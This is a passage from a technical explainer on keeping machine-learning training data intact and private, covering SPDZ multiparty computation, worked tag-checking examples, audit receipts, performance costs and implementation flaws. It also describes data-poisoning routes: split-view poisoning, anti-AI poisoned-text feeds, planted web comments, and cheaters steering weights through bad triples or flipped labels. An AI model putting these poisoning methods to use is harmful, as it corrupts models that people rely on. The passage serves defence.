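Strict checking also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million, a third of the dataset, matched their original hashes. Websites had resized, cropped or recompressed most of the other images still online. A perceptual hash, which stays the same under small changes to a picture, would keep far more of the dataset, but Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on it because attackers can craft a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original. They did not solve the problem of how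 to accept harmless changes while still rejecting malicious ones.

An attacker can also exploit mismatches in a small way that hashes cannot prevent. The download program discards any picture that fails the check, so the owner of a lapsed domain can still decide which pictures go missing. The defence also fails if the curator is dishonest or somebody replaces the list on the curator's website, because the false pictures will then match the false hashes. A signature on the list protects against replacement. For a dishonest curator, Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log like the one that browsers use for website certificates, which would at least stop the curator from quietly giving different lists to different people.

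In 2023 they found no sign that anyone had used split-view poisoning. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. Since then, some people have begun openly feeding bad data to web crawlers to protest against AI. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines several of their tools, including Poison Fountain, which dates from December 2025 and offers poisoned text through a public feed. In the online discussions it analysed, people in 11 threads maintained that such text gets past the filters AI companies apply to training data, while people in 16 expected the filters to remove it. An attacker can also plant text without running a website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found comment sections, where any visitor can post, on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from a recent web crawl. Like the Wikipedia edits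 described earlier, text that arrives by either route is in place before anyone computes a hash.

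## How can several parties share a key that none of them knows?

A cloud company needs the common key to check tags, but it can also use the key to forge them. In 2012, *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*, by Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, introduced SPDZ, a protocol that avoids this problem by having the parties split the key among themselves and check the tags together. SPDZ is a form of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result from data that none of them can read. It detects tampering even if all but one of the parties cheat.

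The hospital now needs two trainers. It splits every pixel and every label into two shares and gives one share to the company and the other to a university. The two train the model together, and neither sees a scan.

### A key, a value and a tag in shares

All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, here 101. The university picks 5 at random as its share of the key and the company picks 12, so the key α is their sum, 17. Nobody has ever known α, because each party picked its own share and knows only that one. If a pixel x has the value 20, its tag αx is 17 × 20 = 340, which is 37 modulo 101.

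| | University's share | Company's share | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| key α | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| value x | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| tag αx | 30 | 7 | 37 |

The simple tag for a common key included a second secret number, β. Without β, anyone who saw the value 20 next to the tag 37 could divide the tag by the value and get the key. SPDZ doesn't need β because nobody sees the tag, only shares of it. The same α can therefore protect every value in a training run.

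The parties can do some of the arithmetic without exchanging messages:

- To add x and y, each party adds its shares of the two values and its shares of the two tags. The result has the right tag because αx + αy = α(x + y).
- To multiply x by a public constant c, each party multiplies its value share and its tag share by c.
- To add a public constant c to x, the university alone adds c to its value share, and each party adds c times its key share to its tag share. The tag then grows by (5 + 12)c = αc.

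The parties also use the last rule to enter a pixel x into the computation. Beforehand, they prepare a random number r in tagged shares, say 90 = 78 + 12, and reveal it only to the hospital. The hospital announces x − r = 20 − 90, which leaves 31. This reveals nothing about x because r is random. The university adds 31 to 78 and gets 8, while the company keeps its 12. In the original design, whoever supplies data is also one of the computing parties and has a private key for checking that the others revealed the right r.

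Earlier protocols gave every party its own key and tagged every share under every key. With seven parties, that makes 49 tags per pixel. In SPDZ, the parties tag the pixel itself, so each party stores one share of a single tag.

### Multiplying two hidden values

Multiplication is harder because (8 + 12) × (y₁ + y₂) contains products of one party's share with the other's. The parties handle these products with a Beaver triple (named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver), which consists of three hidden numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = ab. They prepare triples before they have any data.

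To multiply x and y, the parties reveal two differences, ε = x − a and δ = y − b. Since a and b are random, the differences look random too. Then

xy = (a + ε)(b + δ) = c + εb + δa + εδ

Both ε and δ are now public, so the right-hand side contains only additions and multiplications by constants, which each party can do alone.

With x = 20 and y = 6, the product should be 120, which is 19 modulo 101. Suppose the triple is a = 50, b = 9 and c = ab = 450, which is 46 modulo 101. The parties hold these values as shares, with a = 31 + 19, b = 2 + 7 and c = 40 + 6. They reveal ε = x − a = −30 and δ = y − b = −3, so εδ = 90.

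- The university computes 40 − 30 × 2 − 3 × 31 + 90 = −23, which is 78 modulo 101.
- The company computes 6 − 30 × 7 − 3 × 19 = −261, which is 42.

The shares add up to 120, which is 19 modulo 101. Each party computes its share of the new tag with the same formula, using its shares of the tags of a, b and c.

The parties can use each triple only once. If they reused a to hide another pixel x′, anyone who subtracted x′ − a from x − a would learn x − x′.

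### Catching a false share

For every multiplication, the parties must open two values, meaning that they announce their shares and add them up. A party can cheat at this step by announcing a false share. Suppose the parties open x, and the company announces 15 instead of its true share, 12. The sum is now 23, and the university cannot tell from the sum alone that it should be 20.

To check, each party takes its tag share and subtracts its key share times the opened value:

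- University: 30 − 5 × 23 = −85, which is 16 modulo 101.
- Company: 7 − 12 × 23 = −269, which is 34.

If the opened value is right, the two results add up to αx − αx = 0. With the correct value, 20, they would be 31 and 70, which sum to 101, or 0 modulo 101. Here they add up to 50, so the parties abort.

The company could try to cover this up by also lying about its own result. The sum is off by 3α, so the company would have to add exactly 3α to its 34. It knows the 3, but it knows only its own share of the key α. All 101 values of α are equally likely, and each requires a different correction, so a guess succeeds with probability 1/101.

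However, if the university announced its 16 first, the company could pass by replying 85, which makes the sum 101. Both parties therefore commit to their results before either reveals its own.

A failed check reveals the key. The company knows it added 3 and the sum came to 50, so it can solve −3α = 50 to find that α is 17. The parties must never use that key again. With a common key, by contrast, the company could reject a forged tag and continue.

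Damgård and colleagues originally had the parties open α at the end, after they had committed to everything. A follow-up paper, *Practical Covertly Secure MPC for Dishonest Majority* (Damgård, Keller and colleagues, 2012), introduced the form shown here, which keeps the key secret when the check passes. This form suits training better because the parties can run a check at every checkpoint and continue under the same key.

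### Checking many values at once

Testing every opened value separately would be slow, so the parties test a random mixture of them:

1. They open all the values a₁ to a_T, and only then jointly draw random coefficients r₁ to r_T.
2. Each party computes the mixture A = Σ rⱼaⱼ of the opened values and the same mixture of its tag shares, γᵢ.
3. Each party computes σᵢ = γᵢ − αᵢA, where αᵢ is its key share, and commits to it.
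4. They reveal the σᵢ and abort unless these add up to zero.

Let eⱼ be the error in the j-th opened value, and suppose at least one eⱼ is nonzero. The mixture is then off by E = Σ rⱼeⱼ, and the cheater passes only by adding exactly αE to its result. This can happen in two ways.

The coefficients may happen to make E zero, so that no correction is needed. If the k-th error is not zero, exactly one value of rₖ makes E zero, whatever the other coefficients are. The errors were fixed before anyone knew the coefficients, so the chance that E is zero is 1/p.

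Otherwise E is not zero, and one can divide by it, so only one key α fits whatever correction the cheater adds. The cheater therefore also succeeds in this case with probability at most 1/p. Altogether, the cheater succeeds with probability at most 2/p. Like the argument for the one-time tag, this one holds however much computing power the cheater has.

With p near 2^64, the chance is about 1 in 9 × 10^18, and with p near 2^128, about 1 in 1.7 × 10^38. Small primes also work if the parties use several independent keys at once. Twenty keys modulo 101 would reduce the chance of forging the tags on a single value to about 1 in 10^40, but would require storing twenty tags for that value.

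### Numbers as computers store them

A 64-bit processor drops whatever overflows 64 bits, so its arithmetic is modulo 2^64 rather than modulo a prime. Programmers would like to use this arithmetic directly because it is fast. But the proof above divides by the error, which is impossible modulo a power of two when the error is even.

A cheater can exploit this, for example, by adding an error of 128 to a value modulo 256, which flips its top bit. The necessary correction is 128α, which is 0 if α is even and 128 if α is odd, so the cheater can pass half the time. Making the numbers longer doesn't help.

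SPDZ2k, a variant from 2018, solves the problem by adding extra bits. If the data has k bits, the parties store values and tags modulo 2^(k+s), but treat only the lowest k bits as the actual value. They pick a random key of s bits. With k and s both 8, they calculate modulo 65,536. The correction 128α now takes a different value for each of the 256 possible keys, so the guess succeeds with probability 1/256 instead of 1/2.

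The same holds for any error that changes the data. Such an error has a nonzero bit among its lowest k bits, so 2 divides it at most k − 1 times. Multiplying the key by the error shifts the key up by at most k − 1 places, so the whole key still fits in the k + s available bits. A single forgery therefore succeeds with probability at most 1 in 2^s. A random mixture of errors can have more factors of two, which weakens the batch check by a factor of roughly s, or about six bits when s is 64.

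This method requires longer numbers. Damgård, Escudero and colleagues, in *New Primitives for Actively-Secure MPC over Rings*, describe it as needing slightly more communication but using arithmetic that processors do natively, and they apply it to private machine learning. Escudero, Xing and Yuan, in *More Efficient Dishonest Majority Secure Computation over Z2k via Galois Rings*, keep the modulus at 2^k and get the same protection from a larger number system built on top of it.

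### One step of training

The simplest model to train this way is a linear one. It multiplies each pixel xₖ by a weight wₖ and adds up the products to get a score s, which should be close to 1 for a malignant scan and 0 for a benign one. Training compares the score with the label y and adjusts each weight to

wₖ − η(s − y)xₖ

where η is the step size. At the start, the university and the company hold shares of the pixels, the label and the weights, each with a tag.

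1. They multiply each weight by its pixel, using one triple per pixel, and add up the products locally to get shares of s.
2. They subtract the label. This is local.
3. They multiply the difference s − y by each pixel, using another triple per pixel.
4. They multiply by η, which is public, and subtract the result from the weights. Apart from rounding, this is local too.

The parties use their shares of the weights directly in the next scan, without opening the weights after the step. They open only the finished model, after checking everything else.

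This also protects the order of the scans. Both parties follow the same list, which they can fix in advance or derive from a shared random seed. If the company uses its shares of scan 31 while the university is working on scan 30, the combined value and its tag are meaningless, and the check will almost certainly fail. The company also can't drop or repeat a scan on its own.

A 512 × 512 CT slice has 262,144 pixels, so one step takes 524,288 triples and about a million openings. A single pass through a million slices takes about 10^12 openings. This number affects the security of the final check because the original protocol uses powers of one random number as coefficients, instead of drawing a separate coefficient for every opened value. The error E is then a polynomial of degree T in that number. As with the tag for a long scan, the cheater's chance of passing the check grows with the degree,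 from 2/p to (T + 1)/p. With p near 2^64 and 10^12 openings, it rises to about 1 in 18 million. Using a larger prime or generating all the coefficients from a random seed fixes this.

Fractions also cause trouble. To store 0.25, the parties might multiply it by 65,536 and store 16,384. The product of two such numbers contains the factor twice, so the parties have to divide it by 65,536 and round. They can't do this on each share separately. For example, 60 and 61 are shares of 20 modulo 101, but halving each and rounding down gives 30 and 30, which add up to 60 instead of 10. Rounding therefore needs its own protocol, and so does comparing two numbers, which common kinds of neural network require many times.

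Once the triples are ready, Damgård and colleagues put each party's work at a small constant factor above that of an ordinary computation, but every party has to do all of that work. The hospital can take part itself and trust nobody else, but then it needs the computing power it wanted to rent. Otherwise, it has to trust the company and the university not to collude.

### A correct tag on a wrong triple

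The MAC check shows that nobody has changed a value since it got its tag, but not that c was ever equal to ab. If the triple in the example had c = 47 instead of 46, with a correct tag for 47, the parties would compute 20 × 6 as 20 instead of 19. The tags on the 20 and on all the opened values would be correct, so every check would pass.

This is a realistic danger because of how SPDZ makes triples. The parties encrypt random shares of a and b with a scheme that lets them add and multiply encrypted numbers. They compute an encryption of ab and jointly decrypt it into shares of c. The joint decryption keeps the numbers secret, but a cheating party can add an amount Δ of its choice to the result. The parties then get c = ab + Δ and tag this incorrect value.

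In training, a cheater could use this to steer the model. An error of Δ in the third step of the linear model moves one weight by −ηΔ. By adding such errors to the right triples, the company could set that weight to any value it chose, without altering a scan or forging a tag.

The defence is to use up a second triple to test the first. Call the second triple f, g and h, where h should equal fg. The parties draw a random public number t, open ρ = ta − f and τ = b − g, and then compute and open

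tc − h − τf − ρg − τρ

If both triples are correct, the terms cancel and the result is zero. If the first is off by Δ and the second by Δ′, the result is tΔ − Δ′. When Δ is not zero, this is zero for exactly one value of t. The cheater had to choose both errors before t was known, so it escapes detection with probability 1/p. The parties then discard the second triple because they have revealed numbers related to it, a step cryptographers call sacrificing. This doubles the number of triples needed, so the linear model needs over a million per slice.

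A trusted party could make the triples instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Flexibility Has a Price*, for a login system that compares faces, irises and hands on two servers, one of which may cheat. The system uses SPDZ2k-style tags. The service the user is logging in to prepares the random material, so it knows the numbers that hide the user's data and must never see what the user sends to the servers. For the hospital, such a dealer would save much of the preparation but would add a party that could read the scans by teaming up with one of the trainers.

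### When the parties abort

Like most protocols that tolerate a dishonest majority, SPDZ doesn't identify the cheater. Damgård and colleagues note that this is possible, but they knew no way to do it without making each party do much more work. The company could therefore spoil one training run after another, and the university could not prove which party was responsible.

The protocol can also be unfair at the end, when the parties open the finished model. The company can wait for the university's shares, combine them with its own to read the model, and then refuse to reveal its shares, leaving the hospital without the model. The protocol guarantees that the hospital won't accept a wrong model, but not that it will receive the correct one.

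### Who checks what goes in?

The tags protect the data only from the moment it enters the computation. When the hospital enters a pixel x, it announces x − r, and the parties accept that number without checking it against the scans that the hospital signed last month.

Suppose several hospitals pool their data, and one of them signs a dataset, lets an inspector examine it, and then enters a version with 48 labels changed from "malignant" to "benign". In ordinary training, someone could detect the change by comparing the files with the signed hashes. Here the files are kept secret to protect the patients, so nobody can make that comparison. Checking the SPDZ tags wouldn't reveal the change either, because the tags on the false labels are valid.

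The same problem can arise after training. If the model misses a tumour and the patient asks for an investigation, the hospital responsible can enter its clean dataset instead of the one it used in training, and the investigation finds nothing wrong. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, built a system called Arc to prevent this. They rejected the alternative of keeping the original computation going, with all the shares in place, until somebody asks for an audit. This would be impractical, they argue, because the parties would have to maintain large amounts of secret data for years and such computations scale badly as more parties join.

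Arc instead has every data owner publish a commitment to its dataset and prove that the numbers it enters match. The obvious way to prove this is to recompute a hash of the data inside the joint computation. But hash functions consist of a great many operations on single bits, each of which is expensive on shares. Arc treats the data as a polynomial. The numbers x₁ to x_d become the coefficients of

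g(z) = x₁z + x₂z² + … + x_d z^d

and the owner publishes a polynomial commitment, a short value that fixes g and later lets the owner prove what g equals at any given point without revealing the rest. The check works as follows:

1. The owner picks a random number ω, commits to it and enters it into the computation along with the data.
2. The computing parties jointly draw a random point β.
3. They compute ρ = ω + g(β) from the shares they received and open it. Since β is public, this takes only additions and multiplications by constants. The random ω keeps ρ from revealing anything about the data.
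4. The owner proves that the committed polynomial, plus ω, equals ρ at β, and the parties verify the proof.

Suppose a hospital commits to three labels, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means malignant, but enters 1, 1, 0. The committed polynomial is z + z³ and the entered one is z + z². Let β be 7 and ω be 30, again modulo 101. The parties compute 30 + 7 + 49 = 86 from the entered labels, but the committed polynomial gives 30 + 7 + 343 = 380, which is 77 modulo 101. To pass the check, the hospital would have to prove that the committed polynomial gives 86, which is false. The two polynomials agree only at 0 and 1, so the swap would go unnoticed for 2 of the 101 possible values of β.

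With d numbers, at most d values of β allow a swap to go undetected. Arc works modulo a 253-bit prime, so even for a million slices, or about 2.6 × 10^11 numbers, the chance that β is one of those values is below 1 in 10^64.

The commitment is weaker than the SPDZ check because its security depends on an elliptic-curve problem that a large quantum computer could solve. Arc's commitment scheme also needs public parameters made from a secret number. Anyone who kept that number could produce false proofs, so users have to trust someone to destroy it.

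### Receipts from training to audit

Arc links the stages with signed receipts. After training, the computing parties commit to the model and to the random numbers used in training, so no one can later claim a different sample order. They then jointly sign the list of all commitments. Each data owner checks that its own commitment is on the list and signs as well. Whoever receives the model verifies all these signatures before accepting it.

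When a patient's scan goes through the model, Arc extends the receipt with commitments to the scan and the answer. If the patient later questions the answer, they present the receipt. The hospitals and the model's owner enter their data again, and Arc checks each input against its commitment. If one of them enters something different, the check fails, and in this case the protocol identifies that party, since otherwise a guilty party could stop every investigation anonymously. Once the inputs pass, the computing parties can work out, for instance, which training samples contributed most to the answer, without anybody seeing the samples.

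Lycklama and colleagues measured the overhead this adds to secure training. They compared Arc with two other ways of checking the inputs and committing to the model: hashing inside the computation, and making a separate commitment for every number.

| Model | Secure training | Added by Arc | Added by hashing | Added by separate commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income prediction, 3,000 parameters | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
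| handwritten digits, 431,000 parameters | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| small photographs, 3.9 million parameters | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| language model, 85 million parameters | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

Arc's share of the total shrinks as the model grows, from about 4% to well under 1%. These times are for three parties on a fast local network who all follow the protocol, so the training in the table has no protection against cheating. The researchers estimated times for training that withstands a cheating party by timing a few batches and extrapolating. They also used a form of secret sharing that is faster than SPDZ but needs two of the three parties to be honest. That choice probably makes the two alternatives look better than they would with SPDZ, because they do more of their work inside the joint computation and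 a slower protocol would slow them more.

For single predictions, by contrast, Arc's checks take at least ten times as long as the prediction itself, though that means a few seconds for the small models and a few minutes for the language model. Between 35% and 66% of the extra time is spent converting shares from arithmetic modulo 2^64, which suits training, to arithmetic modulo the 253-bit prime that the commitments need. The patient's receipt is only 720 bytes, but with separate commitments it would be 5 gigabytes for the photograph model.

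Arc ties the training to the commitment, but the hospital makes that commitment when training begins. If it signed a Merkle root of its scans months earlier, there is no proof that the root and the commitment describe the same data, and proving it inside the computation would bring back the computationally heavy hashing. The hospital can avoid that hashing by computing both values when it releases the dataset and signing them together. An inspector who has access to the scans then can recompute both values and confirm that they match.

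## What does training with a divided key cost, and does it hold in practice?

Committing to the data adds relatively little time because secure training is already so slow. The 5.4 days that Lycklama and colleagues measured for a language model covered only hiding the data, which the hospital would have to do with or without tags. Detecting a trainer that cheats takes additional time. Hiding the data and detecting cheating both require preparation, such as making triples, and online work on the scans themselves. Many published timings leave out the preparation. Most are also for inference, applying a finished model to new data, which takes much less work than training.

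### What the tags add during training

*CompactTag* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) timed the online part of training for the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16 and for a Transformer encoder with the dimensions of the language model BERT. Two parties, each with a graphics processor, worked over a 14-gigabit connection and used SPDZ2k, the variant of SPDZ that calculates modulo a power of two. The table gives seconds per training input before and after the paper's proposed improvement.

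| Network | SPDZ2k, total | SPDZ2k, tags only | CompactTag, total | CompactTag, tags only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 46.0 | 11.6 | 36.9 | 2.6 |
| Transformer encoder | 40.7 | 12.6 | 28.9 | 0.6 |
| VGG16 | 133.7 | 44.3 | 93.8 | 2.5 |

Tags take up a quarter to a third of the time in SPDZ2k because the parties repeat every matrix multiplication on the tag shares. CompactTag avoids this by having the parties subtract the hidden product from a random matrix that already has tags, then open the difference. They already do this to round the result, so it adds no traffic. Each party can then compute its tag shares for the product with one multiplication per entry. A cheater may have announced a false difference, so the parties check it with a random mixture of the columns.

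A small example shows why a mixture is so much cheaper. Suppose someone announces that

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50)

where a semicolon separates the rows. To check this without multiplying the matrices again, pick a random column, say (3, 5). The second matrix turns it into (45, 61), and the first turns that into (167, 379). The announced product also turns (3, 5) into (167, 379), so it passes. If its last entry had been 51, the last number would have been 384. With matrices this small, the check takes 12 multiplications and the full product only 8. With 1,000 rows and columns, it takes 3 million instead of a billion. For one layer of the Transformer, CompactTag reduces the multiplications needed for tags by a factor of 384.

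The tag columns in the table show only part of the overhead of protecting against cheating. The parties store 64-bit data in 128-bit shares to make room for the key; without tags, 64-bit shares would be enough. According to Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, doubling the length quadruples the computation for matrix arithmetic and doubles the traffic. By that rule, the Transformer encoder would take about 10 seconds per input without protection, so even with CompactTag, protection roughly triples the online time.

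One pass through a million scans with VGG16 would take about three years at 94 seconds per input. VGG16 is a large network for this kind of training, with about 138 million parameters in its standard version, but the timings are averages over 30 iterations, and nobody trained the network to completion. Inference is further along than training. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) ran the language models BERT and GPT-2 with protection against cheating, and the online phase was about as fast as in leading systems without that protection.

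### Preparation takes longer than the training

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MD-ML*, measured both phases for a sum of 65,536 products, a quarter of the number the linear model needs to score one CT slice. On a fast local network, the online phase took 2.5 milliseconds and 2 megabytes of traffic. Preparation took 8 seconds, about 3,200 times as long, and 1.27 gigabytes, about 630 times as much traffic. Over a simulated long-distance connection of 100 megabits per second, preparation took almost five minutes.

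Training the linear model takes eight times as many triples per slice as this test. At the same rate, preparation would take about 65 seconds and 10 gigabytes of traffic per slice on the local network. A million slices would take two years and 10 petabytes, to train a model far simpler than VGG16. The hospital could shorten the time by renting more machines, but the traffic would stay the same. Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues (2026), in *Dishonest-Majority Secure Computation via PIR-Authenticated Multiplication Triples*, also identify making tagged triples as the bottleneck.

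MD-ML speeds up the online phase by moving some of the openings into preparation. In SPDZ, the parties open two differences for every multiplication, x − a and y − b. In MD-ML, they already know x + λ, where λ is a random mask, because they opened that sum when they computed x. During preparation they also open a − λ. Adding these gives x + a, which serves the same purpose as x − a, so they don't have to open anything for the inputs. They open only the masked result, so a sum of 65,536 products needs only one opening.

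This makes inference much faster. The online phase of classifying one photograph with AlexNet, an older image network, took 7.4 seconds on the local network, compared with 81 seconds for the earlier protocol. Over the long-distance connection, it took about three minutes instead of more than eight hours. Training would benefit less because, although the linear model's score is a single sum, its update needs a separate product for every pixel. The openings per slice would therefore fall from about a million to about 262,000. Preparation takes slightly longer.

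### Detecting cheaters without extra traffic

CompactTag and MD-ML do not change the overhead of generating triples. *Malicious Security Comes Free in SPDZ* (Li and Song, 2026) reduces communication for the whole protocol while still tolerating cheating by all but one party.

When n parties compute on shares without tags, they open a value by sending their shares to one party, which adds them up and sends back the result. This takes about 2n numbers, so a multiplication, which opens two values, takes about 4n. Earlier protocols that detect cheating needed at least 10n or relied on additional encryption. Li and Song's protocol needs 4n, the same as without detection. It checks the computation with a recursive test instead of tagging every intermediate value, and the test's traffic grows more slowly than the number of multiplications.

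With two trainers and 64-bit numbers, 4n comes to 64 bytes per multiplication, or about 34 megabytes per slice for the linear model. At 10n, it would be 84 megabytes. Both figures are much smaller than the 10 gigabytes above because they assume a pseudorandom correlation generator, in which the parties exchange short seeds and each expands its own seed into a long list of shares without further communication.

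Li and Song's protocol needs a generator that produces shares of every product aᵢbⱼ from two lists of random numbers. They note that almost all existing generators for triples generate these as a by-product, so this requirement adds little for anyone who already uses one. "Free" in the title refers to communication, and expanding the seeds still takes computing time, which a count of transmitted numbers doesn't include.

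### Trusting two trainers out of three

The hospital can avoid most of the preparation if it adds a third trainer and assumes that at least two of the three are honest. Yuan and colleagues cite an earlier inference test in which a protocol for a dishonest majority took 277 times as long as one for an honest majority.

In *The Communication-Friendly Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning against Malicious Adversaries*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hide each value x behind a mask r, which is the sum of two halves. One party knows both halves but not the masked value. The other two know the masked value and one half each. The saving comes from the first party, which can multiply the masks in the clear and share out the result, so nobody has to make triples under encryption.

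The party with the masks could share out a false product, so the parties test a random mixture of all the multiplications before they open the final result. The traffic for this test grows only with the logarithm of the number of multiplications. For each multiplication, the parties send three numbers, one in preparation and two online, and a sum of any number of products requires no more than that. During inference with image networks, the test took far less time than the online phase. But if the party with the masks colludes with either of the others, the two can read every scan.

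*TrustDDL*, by Nikiel, Mirabi and Binnig, reports training times for a small handwritten-digit network with about 99,000 parameters and compares its system with Falcon, an earlier one for three parties.

| System | If a party cheats | Time per training image | Traffic per training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | no protection | 0.051 seconds | 1.8 MB |
| Falcon | detects it and aborts | 0.083 seconds | 5.1 MB |
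| TrustDDL | no protection | 5.9 seconds | 56 MB |
| TrustDDL | detects it and continues | 8.5 seconds | 68 MB |

Protection against tampering adds 62% to Falcon's time and nearly triples its traffic. At these speeds, five passes through the 60,000 training images would take Falcon seven hours and TrustDDL a month. These timings are for one image at a time, and both would be faster with larger batches.

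### A helper or a small chip

Asterisk, another protocol, keeps the assumption that all but one of the trainers may cheat, and adds a helper that has no data of its own. The helper knows all the masks, while the trainers know only the masked values. It makes the prepared numbers and sends them to the trainers. It releases the masks for the result only if the check has passed, so either every trainer gets the model or none does.

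Like any dealer, the helper can read the scans if it colludes with just one trainer. It could also send wrong triples with correct tags, which the check can't detect, so the protocol has to assume the helper follows the rules.

*Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Asterisk to image networks. It replaces the usual activation function, which involves a comparison and is therefore slow on shares, with a polynomial of degree 4. On a local network, AlexNet classified a photograph in 62 seconds, compared with 417 seconds for MD-ML. Yuan and colleagues had measured 7.4 seconds for MD-ML with AlexNet and the same collection of photographs. The later test used a different computer and a slower simulated connection with some packet loss, so the speed-up may not carry over to other set-ups. Wang, Chang and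 colleagues also trained their networks on readable data, with an ordinary network as a teacher, and used the protocol only for inference, so a hospital that wants to hide its training scans could not use the same method.

The helper can also be a piece of hardware. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, place a small protected module next to the graphics processor in each of two servers. Function secret sharing splits a function, such as a comparison, into two keys. Each server applies its key to a masked input and gets a share of the answer. The servers can use each key only once, and a dealer normally has to make and send the keys. With protection against cheating, the keys for a single BERT inference total 37.6 gigabytes.

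In the new design, the modules make the keys themselves, which reduces this to less than a megabyte. The graphics processor still does the heavy arithmetic, and the modules check its results before releasing anything. The time per inference falls from 43.9 seconds to 3.8 seconds. Protection against cheating accounts for more than half of those 3.8 seconds. These figures come from a performance model that the researchers calibrated on an earlier design, not from a finished chip.

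Unlike an enclave that runs the whole training, the module would take up less than a thousandth of the area of a modern graphics processor. But it can still read the data, so the hospital has to trust whoever makes it. The design also doesn't cover physical attacks.

### Two checks at once

The proofs behind these protocols assume that the software does exactly what the protocol prescribes. *Rushing at SPDZ* (Kyster, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) examined three open-source implementations of SPDZ: MP-SPDZ, SCALE-MAMBA and FRESCO. It found that the MAC check can leak the key to a cheating party, which can exploit the leak when the software runs several computations at once. Two of the three implementations were vulnerable to this attack, which lets the cheater falsify results and sometimes learn other parties' inputs. The paper also found other problems in all three.

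In the last section's simplified example, the company learned from a failed check that the key α was 17. This leak does no harm if everybody stops at once. But programs split their work into threads to use all the cores of a processor, and these threads run side by side and may share a key. The company can deliberately fail the check in one thread, calculate α, and then add 3 to an opened value in another. The results there would add up to 50, as before, but the company also adds 3α = 51 to its own. The sum is then 101, which is 0 modulo 101, so the check passes. If the second thread finishes before it is notified of the failure in the first, the university accepts a false value.

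The fix is to coordinate the checks so that no thread relies on another's unchecked results, and to discard the key after any failure. MP-SPDZ's *Security Fixes* lists both changes and credits Kyster and colleagues with reporting the cross-thread attack.

The same list includes simpler mistakes. One program never initialised the key for calculations on single bits, so all the key's shares were zero. When the key α is 0, every correct tag is also 0, so any false value passes the check. In another case, every 64th random bit was always zero, which the developers noticed only when it disrupted the starting weights of machine-learning models. One error was in the published SPDZ2k protocol, which originally checked only the bits that carry data and so gave a cheater a good chance of success. Kyster and colleagues consider none of the open-source software for secure multiparty computation ready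 for production. A hospital that used it today would be relying on code with a recent history of serious errors, even if the proofs give a cheater only a small chance of success.

### What an abort costs

*Extending the Security of SPDZ with Fairness* (Veldhuizen, Spini and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single cheater can make SPDZ abort. If the parties check the tags only at the end, one false share can waste months of training. Checking them at every checkpoint limits the loss to the work done since the previous checkpoint.

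To restart, the parties still have to throw away all the remaining triples, because their tags use the leaked key. At the rate measured for MD-ML, replacing a stock for 1,000 slices would take 18 hours and 10 terabytes.

Once the company knows α, it can also tamper with the saved checkpoint. If it adds 1 to its share of a weight and α to its share of the weight's tag, the two will still match. The parties could prevent this by giving each checkpoint a second set of tags, under a spare key that they use only after a failure. Every checkpoint would then take more work to create, including those the parties never need.

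An abort can also leak information. In a selective failure attack, the cheater introduces an error that makes the check fail only if some hidden value is, say, 1. The cheater then learns the value by seeing whether the run stops. Several of the repairs in MP-SPDZ addressed attacks of this kind.

If fewer than half the parties cheat, stronger guarantees are possible. Under that condition, Veldhuizen and colleagues add fairness to SPDZ with little overhead, so a cheater can't get the result while denying it to the others. TrustDDL goes further and finishes the training despite a cheater. It splits each value in three separate ways and spreads the shares so that every party can reconstruct the value six times. One cheater can spoil at most four of the six, and the two correct results agree. As in SPDZ, the parties commit to their shares before revealing them.

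This resilience probably isn't the main reason TrustDDL is so slow, since it is already more than 100 times slower than Falcon when neither protects against cheating. The hospital would also have to stay involved throughout training, because the owner of the data and model must supply the triples and compute the network's last layer at each step. When TrustDDL compares two hidden numbers, all three trainers learn which is larger, and this reveals something about the scans.

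Identifying the cheater would at least make sabotage risky. When SPDZ aborts with two trainers, the honest one knows that the other cheated, but the hospital only hears each accuse the other. With proof that the company cheated, the hospital could refuse to pay it and hire another. It could not let the university continue alone, because the university would then see the scans. Because the shares are additive, the saved weights cannot be recovered without the company's shares. Unless someone has kept a copy of those shares, the university and the new company have to restart training from the beginning.

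## How can federated learning detect a false update or a false total?

Federated learning avoids slow training on shares by leaving the scans where they are. The company sends the current model to several hospitals. Each hospital trains it briefly on its own scans and returns an update, which lists how much to change each weight. The company adds up the updates, applies the total to the model and starts the next round. The hospitals now need their own computing power, and the company does little more than add. Nobody can alter a scan in transit, but a hospital can send a false update and the company can announce a false total.

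### Adding up updates that the company cannot read

Attackers can learn a lot about the training scans from an update, and can sometimes reconstruct them. Secure aggregation lets the company learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update. The standard method, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, hides each update with masks that cancel out in the sum.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to change one weight by 12, 7 and 20, again modulo 101. Each pair agrees on a secret number using Diffie-Hellman: 31 for A and B, 64 for A and C, 77 for B and C. The first hospital in each pair adds the number to its update, and the second subtracts it from its own.

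- A sends 12 + 31 + 64 = 107, which is 6.
- B sends 7 − 31 + 77 = 53.
- C sends 20 − 64 − 77 = −121, which is 81.

The company adds 6, 53 and 81 and gets 140, which is 39 modulo 101, the same as 12 + 7 + 20. A real model has many weights, so each pair uses a generator to expand its secret into one mask per weight.

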